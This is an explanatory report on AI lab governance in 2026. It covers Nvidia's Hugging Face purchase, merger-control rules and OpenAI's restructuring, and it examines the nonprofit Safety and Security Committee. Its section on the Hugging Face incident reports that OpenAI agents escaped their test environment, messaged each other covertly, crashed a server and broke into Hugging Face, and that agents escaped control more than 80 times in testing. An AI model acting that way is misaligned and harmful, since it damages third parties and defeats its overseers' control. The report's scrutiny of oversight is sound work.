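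Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face raises the same problem on a larger scale, because developers at many competing companies publish and download AI models there. Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion deal in September 2026 and promised to leave the platform open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*.

Such a public promise does little by itself to bind Nvidia, because a parent company can replace its subsidiary's directors and policies. Suppose that in 2028 Nvidia wanted Hugging Face to rank models higher if they ran best on Nvidia's chips. Users could complain and leave, but they could sue only if they had a contract that ruled out the change. A competition authority could make openness a condition of approving a purchase and punish the buyer for breaking it.

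The licences on the models are more durable. Many developers publish under licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants irrevocable rights to use and share the work. If Hugging Face removed such a model, anyone who had downloaded it could put it on another site. Nvidia would still control the most convenient place to find models, along with its search rankings, prices and rules.

### How competition authorities define control

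British merger law recognizes three levels of control, two of which don't require a majority of the votes. The lowest level is "material influence", where one firm can significantly affect another's policy. A stake of more than 25% of the votes usually suffices, but board seats or commercial dependence can also count. The next level is "de facto control", where one firm decides the other's policy in practice. The highest level is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes.

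The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces this law, applied it to Microsoft's deal with Inflection in September 2024. Microsoft had not bought the company, but the CMA decided that the team, its know-how and the licence together made up enough of a business for the deal to count as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Pi had few British users and Inflection was not a strong competitor. The decision made it harder for large firms to avoid merger review in Britain by hiring a company's team instead of buying the company.

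The CMA reached a different result on OpenAI in March 2025. It found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, despite having no vote on the nonprofit's board. In an inquiry that began soon after Altman's return in 2023, the CMA examined whether that influence had since grown into de facto control. It concluded that it had not, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for computing. Without a change in the level of control there was no new merger to review, but the CMA said this did not clear the partnership of all competition concerns.

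The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also looked at Google's partnership with Anthropic and decided in November 2024 that Google did not have material influence. Anthropic has since taken on much larger obligations to Google, so the finding may be a poor guide to the relationship in late 2026.

Under American rules for reporting mergers in advance, a firm controls a corporation if it holds at least half of the voting stock or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. Amazon does not control Anthropic by that definition, however much non-voting stock it buys. But American competition law also covers smaller purchases and contracts that harm competition, so it can apply to a partnership even when neither company controls the other.

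In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They used non-public information that the agency had legally required the companies to provide. They found that the cloud firms had received shares or claims on revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to keep parts of the business exclusive. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services, and the partners could gain access to sensitive technical and business information.

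The report did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at deals in which large firms hire a startup's team without buying the company. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its ties to cloud companies have already attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

These authorities ask whether a deal gives customers less choice or makes it harder for others to compete. They could block a purchase that would raise the price of AI services, but they have no general power to block one on the grounds that the buyer takes safety less seriously. Their investigations still help in judging a lab's independence, because the companies must show the authorities contracts that outsiders never see.

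### Do the partners influence safety decisions?

These firms arguably supply money and computers and leave safety to the labs. Amazon and Google cannot elect Anthropic's directors. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board after the 2023 crisis but gave up the seat in July 2024, and it later failed to keep OpenAI from working with Amazon. No partner is known to have objected when OpenAI scrapped its release in September 2026 or when Anthropic delayed training a model. The partners would also suffer if a model they had financed and sold caused serious harm.

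Zinner similarly notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over its financing and rent, but that this does not show they have used those rights to pressure the company. That is fair, but such pressure would be hard to detect, because a supplier does not have to ask for an early release if the lab's managers already know that a delay could cost them billions of dollars in financing. According to Observer, Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that partners with several roles may have incentives that do not fully match its own.

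The public evidence therefore supports a limited version of the argument. There is no public case of a partner ordering a lab to release a model, and the voting rules would make such an order easy to refuse. Much less is known about how the contracts affect managers who are deciding whether to delay a release. No lab is publicly known to have held back a model long enough to miss a funding target, so nobody outside these companies has seen how a partner would respond.

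## What did OpenAI's nonprofit keep in the 2025 restructuring?

After the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the company, but most of its directors were new. According to Transformer, news broke in September 2024 that Sam Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit's board.

Under a plan OpenAI published that December, a new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and other critics of the plan, points out that the nonprofit would have had no more power than any minority stockholder. The nonprofit's board would have lost the power to dismiss the chief executive or stop a release.

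OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise enough capital, and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded. The terms of the $6.6 billion it had just raised also pressured it to remove the caps on investors' returns.

### Objections to the plan

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from April 2025, argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, not to build it. On this view, the nonprofit's main way to serve that purpose was its control over how OpenAI develops AGI, and a larger budget for hospitals and schools could not replace that control.

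Others objected to the price. In January 2025 the nonprofit's proposed stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation ($157 billion) and 9% of the valuation it was seeking in its next fundraising ($340 billion).

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could act on both objections. Under Delaware law, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She began her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state.

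### Musk's offer to buy control

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company. OpenAI's board rejected the offer within days. The nonprofit had no shares that Musk could buy without the directors' consent, and the directors had no duty to accept the highest bid.

The offer still made the December plan harder to defend. A charity that gives up a valuable asset should get a fair price for it, and Musk had offered more than three times the reported $30 billion. His bid is only a rough guide to what control was worth, because it also covered the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps. Musk also owned a competing lab and was suing OpenAI, so he may have had reasons to bid that had little to do with the value of what he was bidding for.

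The bid also showed OpenAI's managers that they might need the nonprofit. Under the December plan, a buyer who acquired most of the voting shares could have replaced the company's board. A week after the offer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to prevent a hostile takeover, as Not For Private Gain notes. The nonprofit may have some of its present powers because the directors feared a takeover by Musk.

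### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the company and become a large shareholder in it. The business would still become a PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

A week later, Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would not have to put the mission first. The existing company's operating agreement imposed that duty, but directors of a public benefit corporation by default only have to balance the mission against other interests. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta on 15 May that a petition against its plans contained "serious misconceptions", and repeated that the nonprofit would stay in charge. When a later version of the plan gave the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both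 officials to reject it, arguing that OpenAI had plainly operated as a for-profit business since at least November 2023.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object, because OpenAI had accepted their conditions in two restructuring agreements: California's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a similar statement of no objection from Delaware.

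### Who appoints and removes the directors

The Foundation holds a special class of stock in OpenAI Group, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The stock also gives it the power to remove directors, but the California agreement uses the word "sole" only for appointments.

OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also lets stockholders other than the Foundation remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain. Only the Foundation can fill the empty seats.

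Such a vote would be hard to win against the Foundation, which held 26% of the company at the restructuring. If every share has one vote, opponents would need about 90% of the remaining 74% to reach two-thirds of the total. Microsoft, with 27%, could block them alone by abstaining.

A takeover bid today would differ from Musk's because a bidder who bought every share the Foundation did not own would still gain no board seats. The bidder could remove three of the company's nine directors each year, but the Foundation could replace them with three people who held the same views. Investors could still use the threat of removal to make directors who wanted to keep their jobs more cautious about delaying profitable models.

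The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to alter the stated mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares, or amend the certificate in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. It also needs consent to create other shares that can vote in the election of directors, except for some issuances of Class B shares. The agreement does not explain the voting rights of Class B shares.

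### Dismissing the chief executive

OpenAI made it harder to dismiss its chief executive. In 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it, but the company's new bylaws require two-thirds of its non-employee directors. This comes from David Schizer, Musk's paid expert in the 2026 trial, as summarized in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

Altman is the only employee among the company's nine directors, so six of the other eight would have to vote to dismiss him. The Foundation could get around this by replacing the company directors who supported Altman with new ones who would dismiss him. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, this would take six of its eleven members. But they would have to remove several colleagues first, which would give the investors and staff who reversed his last dismissal time to organize.

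### The rule on safety and security

On safety and security issues, the agreement allows OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

Delaware law allows this because it lets a certificate of incorporation change the directors' usual powers and duties. *Not For Private Gain* traces the rule to Article III of the certificate, which the company cannot amend without the Foundation's written approval.

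Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion over six months, but tests suggest it could help criminals attack power stations. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the revenue against the danger and release the model with a warning. OpenAI's directors, however, are not allowed to count the $2 billion as a benefit to stockholders.

Directors could still give weight to financial interests by claiming that this serves the mission. A director might argue that OpenAI needs revenue to build AGI safely, or that a delay would help a less careful competitor. Some such arguments may be right, and a court would find it hard to tell the sincere ones from excuses. The mission is also broad enough that directors must decide for themselves how much danger it permits.

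The scope of the rule is equally unclear, because neither the agreement nor the certificate defines "safety and security". The rule clearly covers withdrawing a model that helps people make weapons. It might or might not cover a contract with the Pentagon, a budget cut for a safety team or a campaign against a new AI law. If the company treats such a decision as ordinary business, its directors can balance the mission against profits. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not expressly cover lobbying. A year later, Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that OpenAI still had not explained how it interpreted "safety and security".

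### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. It can require measures to reduce a model's risks, up to halting its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send this contract to Bonta's office but has not published it. The committee's detailed powers come from a September 2024 board resolution, which is also unpublished.

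The agreement is clearer about releases than about training. The SSC oversees safety in "model development and deployment", but the agreement's only example of something the SSC can halt is a release. The SSC could presumably also stop a training run by calling that a measure to reduce risk. The lack of clarity about training matters because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during tests in July 2026.

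A majority of the Foundation's directors could probably narrow the committee's powers with a new resolution. They would have to notify Bonta before making any material change, but the agreement does not require his consent. The contract adds limited protection because the same people hold most of the seats on both parties' boards.

### Two directors out of eleven

The chair of the SSC, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer, and he receives all the information its directors receive. When OpenAI restructured, the other seven Foundation directors were also directors of the company.

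The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find at least one more director who would serve only the Foundation. In July 2026 it instead added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline.

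The California text calls for a "current" director of the nonprofit to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. But Delaware asked only that two directors, including the SSC's chair, not sit on the company's board. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the condition.

Nine directors sit on both boards, and their duties can conflict. At the Foundation they owe their loyalty to the mission, but at the company they must also weigh the stockholders' interests on everything outside safety and security. When the Foundation considers whether to replace the company's directors, most of the people voting are deciding on their own seats. Kolter and Christiano, the other two Foundation directors, would need at least four of the nine to form a majority.

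OpenAI's *Our structure* says that sharing directors between the Foundation and the company avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about its models than outsiders would. But OpenAI could have given more Foundation directors the access that Kolter has without making them directors of the company.

Some directors have other ties to OpenAI's business. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, is also chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, and that Altman and Adam D'Angelo both personally owned Cerebras stock. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's own board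 decides who qualifies.

### Notice to the attorneys general

The Foundation must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change in its mission, or a reduction of the Class N rights. Moving either headquarters out of California also requires notice. Bonta can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. If the notice omits material facts, it counts as not filed under the agreement.

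Advance notice gives Bonta less power than a veto would. If the Foundation agreed to give up its right to appoint directors, he would have three weeks to persuade it to reconsider or to go to court. That is still much better than learning of the change after OpenAI had completed the deal and new investors had paid for their shares, because a judge might then be reluctant to undo it.

The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and in November 2026 he sued it over its safety practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

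### Who owns the company

The restructuring valued OpenAI Group at about $500 billion:

| Holder, October 2025 | Share of the company | Approximate value | Directors it can appoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | All |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | None |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | None |

The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation would receive more the further the price has risen. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares this could be.

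These percentages change whenever OpenAI sells new stock. Not For Private Gain reported that the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. OpenAI's March funding round valued the company at $852 billion, so the Foundation's share had probably fallen to a little under a quarter. This dilution did not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors.

### What the nonprofit lost with the profit cap

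The restructuring removed both the caps on investors' returns and the nonprofit's right to all returns above them. Each shareholder now benefits from OpenAI's growth in proportion to its stake.

Which arrangement is better for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Assume that all the investors' capped claims add up to $1 trillion, that the Foundation keeps its 26%, and that the warrant pays nothing. The $1 trillion is an illustration, because OpenAI never published the total:

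| What OpenAI turns out to be worth | The nonprofit's part under the cap | The nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two columns are equal when the total value minus $1 trillion equals 26% of the total, which happens at $1 trillion divided by 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit gains from the new terms below that value and loses above it. OpenAI was getting close by early November 2026, when investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

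The old right was valuable even when OpenAI was worth much less, because it would pay so much in the best case. If OpenAI were to end up worth either $500 billion or $5 trillion, then under the same assumptions the cap would give the nonprofit more on average as long as the chance of the higher figure was above about 5%. Investors who valued a company with enormous costs at $500 billion surely thought it had more than a negligible chance of growing tenfold. Before the deal, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, Transformer reported.

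The warrant offsets some of this loss, but perhaps not much at a valuation of $5 trillion. If the company grew from $500 billion to $5 trillion without issuing new shares, its share price would be exactly ten times higher, and the warrant pays only above that price.

OpenAI's best reply is that the cap might have prevented it from becoming so valuable. Altman said on the day of the restructuring that the company had taken on about $1.4 trillion in financial obligations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors might not have supplied that much for capped returns. A 26% stake in a large company is worth more than the surplus profits of one that ran out of money, and the Foundation can sell stock and spend the proceeds now. Still, OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors while keeping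 the caps on old ones, or given the nonprofit a larger stake in exchange for removing them.

The nonprofit also lost much of its control over ordinary business. Before the restructuring, it managed OpenAI's commercial arm, and the mission came first in every decision. It had also reserved the right to govern AGI. Now it chooses the board and can intervene over safety and security, but it has no separate right to decide what OpenAI does with AGI.

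### Was the settlement good enough?

Jennings set out to keep the safety mission ahead of profit, preserve the nonprofit's control, and make sure the deal treated it fairly. She hired the financial firm Moelis to help assess the terms. California Attorney General Bonta similarly defended the result as protecting both safety and the charity's assets (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). OpenAI called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

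The attorneys general secured much more control for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan would have given it. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have become a rich foundation with no say over OpenAI's models, but it now appoints the company's whole board and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though it thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable mission.

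The new structure compares less well with the one before 2025. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told the Associated Press that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He overstated the case, since the nonprofit had dismissed the chief executive two years earlier, and Kolter later testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested delays to models. But Weissman was right that the power to appoint directors gives the nonprofit little control if the same people sit on both boards and want the same things.

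Not For Private Gain warned that if most of the Foundation's directors are mainly loyal to the company, its voting rights mostly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. This would still satisfy one aim of OpenAI's founders, to stop a big technology firm from taking over, but it would not make the directors any more careful.

The critics also feared that the warrant could tempt the Foundation to favour speed. This seems a smaller problem than the overlapping boards. The warrant depends on the share price after 15 years, so a six-month delay to one model would rarely change whether it pays out, while a disaster could make it worthless. The directors' other connections to OpenAI's business give them more immediate reasons to avoid delays.

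### Would a stock-market listing or a sale of shares end its control?

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing but had not decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Altman said in September that the listing would not happen before 2027.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. New investors would buy ordinary shares, which carry no right to elect directors, and the Foundation would still hold its Class N stock. But banks or large investors might ask OpenAI to weaken the Class N rights before they invested. The Foundation would have to agree to the change and notify Bonta, though nine of the eleven people making that decision would also be directors of the company raising the money. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm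 publicly that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing.

The Foundation could also sell its entire 26% and still appoint the board, because Class N is separate from its ordinary stock. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, presents this as a risk investors should know about. A charity with no money in the company could cancel the company's most profitable product without losing anything. That might be good for safety, since the Foundation would no longer profit from a rising share price.

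If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares, however, it would have more difficulty protecting directors from removal. With 26%, it can defeat a removal vote if holders of about another 8% join it. Without those shares, it would need support from holders of more than a third of the company. Investors could then more easily remove a third of the board each year, although the Foundation would still choose every replacement.

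The Foundation could end its control by giving up the Class N shares, a decision the California agreement leaves to its board. Doing so would probably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice, but no outside investor could force the Foundation to do it.

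## Has OpenAI's nonprofit used its power over safety decisions?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and it has asked for a delay at least twice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified to this in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, and it is still unclear what the committee knew about the events leading up to it.

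### The two requests for delay

Kolter told the court that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported the same two requests.

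Kolter's testimony is fairly good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. He had a reason to present the committee as active, because OpenAI was defending itself against the claim that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, but he was under oath. Even Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, rates OpenAI as compliant on this point.

The quoted testimony does not say which models were delayed, for how long, or why. A delay could be a three-day wait for a missing test result or a six-month halt over a dangerous capability.

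The dates of the two requests are also missing, and one or both may have come before the October 2025 restructuring, because the committee is older than that. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, with Sam Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). That September it became a separate oversight committee with authority to delay launches, as Jay Peters reported in The Verge. Kolter became its chair, and Altman was no longer a member. Kolter's testimony could therefore cover about twenty months.

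Kolter also spoke of the SSC making requests, although it can order a halt. Management may agree to such requests because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for delays that were easy to accept. There is no publicly known case in which the SSC refused to allow a model release that management wanted.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents running on those models escaped from the closed environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, as Booth recounted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Not For Private Gain and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe a series of earlier warnings:

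| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board | A team noticed this in May but did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4 July | The agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July |
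| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not realize that its models were responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI traced it to its own agents and announced this on 21 July |

The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue matters most, because the attack was still two weeks away. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. But on-call staff made this decision, and there is no public evidence that they were thinking about OpenAI's profits. They seem to have misjudged an alert. A rule for directors can't prevent that kind of mistake unless someone brings the alert to them.

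The committee's best-known power also comes late in a model's development. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the main cause of the attack was a highly capable research model used only internally. Kolter had described a review before release, which a research model may never reach.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, applies to models that the company uses internally. But OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so staff who consulted it in June 2026 would have found no mention of the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework.

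Staff had three warnings in less than eight weeks, and one OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A committee of outside directors cannot review every security alert, and on 27 June it might well have accepted the staff's judgement. But if Kolter had received a monthly list of such incidents, he might have asked why agents kept getting out. Management also lacked information, because the automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

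### The committee's part in the investigation

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack, it said it was conducting a review with external advisors and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". That oversight could mean that the committee chose the investigators and questioned staff without their managers present, or only that it read a draft of the findings. DoControl, a security company, wrote that OpenAI was regularly briefing the committee on new controls that would slow its research. This account is second-hand, and a briefing does not necessarily give the committee a decision to make.

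OpenAI also asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only the period from 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. Their 91-page analysis covers a period that began ten days after the decision of 27 June. OpenAI described their task as assessing how the models behaved, which may explain the dates. But the limited dates meant that only OpenAI examined how its staff had responded to the earlier warnings.

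It is unclear who chose those dates. If the SSC approved them, it gave up the chance to get an independent account of the decisions it most needed to understand. If management chose them without asking the SSC, the committee's oversight of the review was weaker than OpenAI's statement suggests.

Kolter, a member of the committee, had made no public comment on the incidents by the second week of September, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about what he thought of its safety practices, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report.

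### Did the committee agree, object or not know?

The committee may have known about the warnings and agreed that the tests could continue. Kolter's testimony that nobody had resisted its requests would fit a committee that usually agrees with management. If the committee did know and let the tests continue, its members misjudged the danger, and extra powers would not have helped. The Foundation would need directors more willing to doubt what staff told them.

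The most likely explanation for the decisions of 27 June and 7 July seems to be that nobody told the committee, because on-call staff made the first decision and OpenAI did not understand how serious the problem was. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI later admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders don't know whether the committee received a similar count. If it did not, OpenAI needs a firm rule about which incidents staff must report to the committee, and how quickly.

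The committee's members may also have objected in private. Outsiders apparently learned about the two earlier requests for delay only because Kolter had to testify, so the committee's public silence in July is weak evidence that it did nothing. But if the committee asked OpenAI to stop the tests and OpenAI continued, the committee's power over releases did not in practice extend to testing.

The nonprofit may have used its power in some safety decisions but not others. The committee knew about the attack by early September, when OpenAI began releasing its Astra model. Since the committee has the final say on such releases, it presumably approved this one or chose not to stop it. It has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it demanded changes first.

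### Who works for the committee?

All the committee's members are part-time directors. For example, Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had no chief executive. It had made its first full-time hires only in March, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations.

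At Musk's trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, and the Foundation does not need its own laboratory. But it does need people who can check the company's safety claims, and his answer suggests that he did not see this as a job for its staff.

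Kolter told the jury that the company had about 200 people working on safety. They know the models far better than any outside director could, but they report to the company's managers. The SSC receives its safety briefings from company leadership, and a committee that learns about risks mainly from management will find it hard to notice what management has missed or left out. The old board had a similar problem in 2023, when it relied on Altman for safety information.

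Under the California agreement, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The contract that sets out the details is not public. Company employees on loan could save the committee a lot of work, but they might hesitate to criticize managers who will later decide their pay and promotion.

The Foundation should be able to afford technical investigators. In March, it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and ten investigators at $1 million each would cost $10 million, or 1% of that. It may already have such help and not have announced it, perhaps from outside experts, but if it doesn't, it has chosen to spend its money on other things.

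In May Kolter listed a preparedness team among OpenAI's safety teams. OpenAI has since dissolved that team and given its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-generated summary. The OECD summary places the dissolution after the Hugging Face attack, while the *OpenAI Report Card* places it just before.

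Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research of two safety groups that OpenAI had closed earlier. But dissolving a team can leave no single group responsible for answering the committee's questions about catastrophic risks. There is no public record of whether OpenAI consulted the committee before making the change.

The SSC may soon have better sources of information. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. It is unclear whether they will give their findings directly to the SSC, which would let its members compare them with what management says.

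### Paul Christiano's appointment

Before September 2026, much depended on Kolter personally because he was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Fortune (2025) noted that the California agreement named only him and Rob Bonta.

The OpenAI Foundation then gave Paul Christiano seats on its board and on the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems act as people intend. He helped develop a widely used method of training models with human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Like Kolter, he can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

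Christiano's appointment changes the SSC more than it changes the full board. In September 2024 the committee had four members: Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The last three are also directors of the company. If the other members are the same and the committee decides by majority vote, Kolter used to need two of those three to win a vote, but with Christiano's support he now needs only one. On the full board, Kolter and Christiano still need four other votes.

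Company directors would still hold three of the committee's five seats. They won't necessarily side with management, since one of them, D'Angelo, voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. But they also have to work with the other directors on the company's board, which could make them reluctant to oppose the company.

Christiano is more worried about AI than most directors of technology companies. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He called these subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

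He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's record is hard to judge by that standard because little of it is public. His reputation gives him some influence beyond his vote. If he resigned in protest, regulators and investors would hear about it, even if he could not reveal what the committee had discussed.

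The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was partly a public relations move, because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. That may be true, but his vote counts the same either way. His limited time is a more practical concern, since he also works as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models. He will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government gets less of his help because of the appointment.

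### How fair are the critics?

Not For Private Gain calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public" and gives a mixed assessment of the first year. It lists OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with the rule that puts the mission first on safety questions, and with the duty to give the Foundation enough resources. This assessment predates Christiano's appointment. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and argues that no one could realistically have expected the nonprofit's mission to come before profits.

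Both had reasons to expect the arrangement to fail, which might have influenced how they interpreted unclear evidence. But many of their facts come from OpenAI's own publications and sworn testimony, and OpenAI has not publicly named anyone who works full-time for the SSC. Their criticism of the committee's resources is therefore strong.

The critics' case that OpenAI broke the mission-first rule is weaker. The Hugging Face attack shows that OpenAI's testing was unsafe, but companies can make bad safety decisions for reasons other than profit. To show a breach, they would need to know which decisions reached the directors and what the directors considered. OpenAI could help by publishing the minutes of those discussions, or at least a summary.

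OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that every major AI lab had found similar problems, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organizations' systems. Not For Private Gain acknowledges these incidents but considers OpenAI's arguably the most serious, partly because so many agents worked together.

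Pusateri's answer mainly covers what the company did after the attack. It does not explain how the nonprofit supervised the company beforehand, which is what the critics most want to know.

### The first annual report

Under the California agreement, the company's first yearly report on its progress towards the mission was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by mid-November.

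Not For Private Gain says the report should explain when the SSC has required safeguards or delayed models, and how it learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. It says the report should also cover how much money and how many people the committee has, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. These are sensible questions, but the agreement only calls for the report to cover progress towards the mission, so a report could describe scientific discoveries and charitable grants at length and barely mention the committee.

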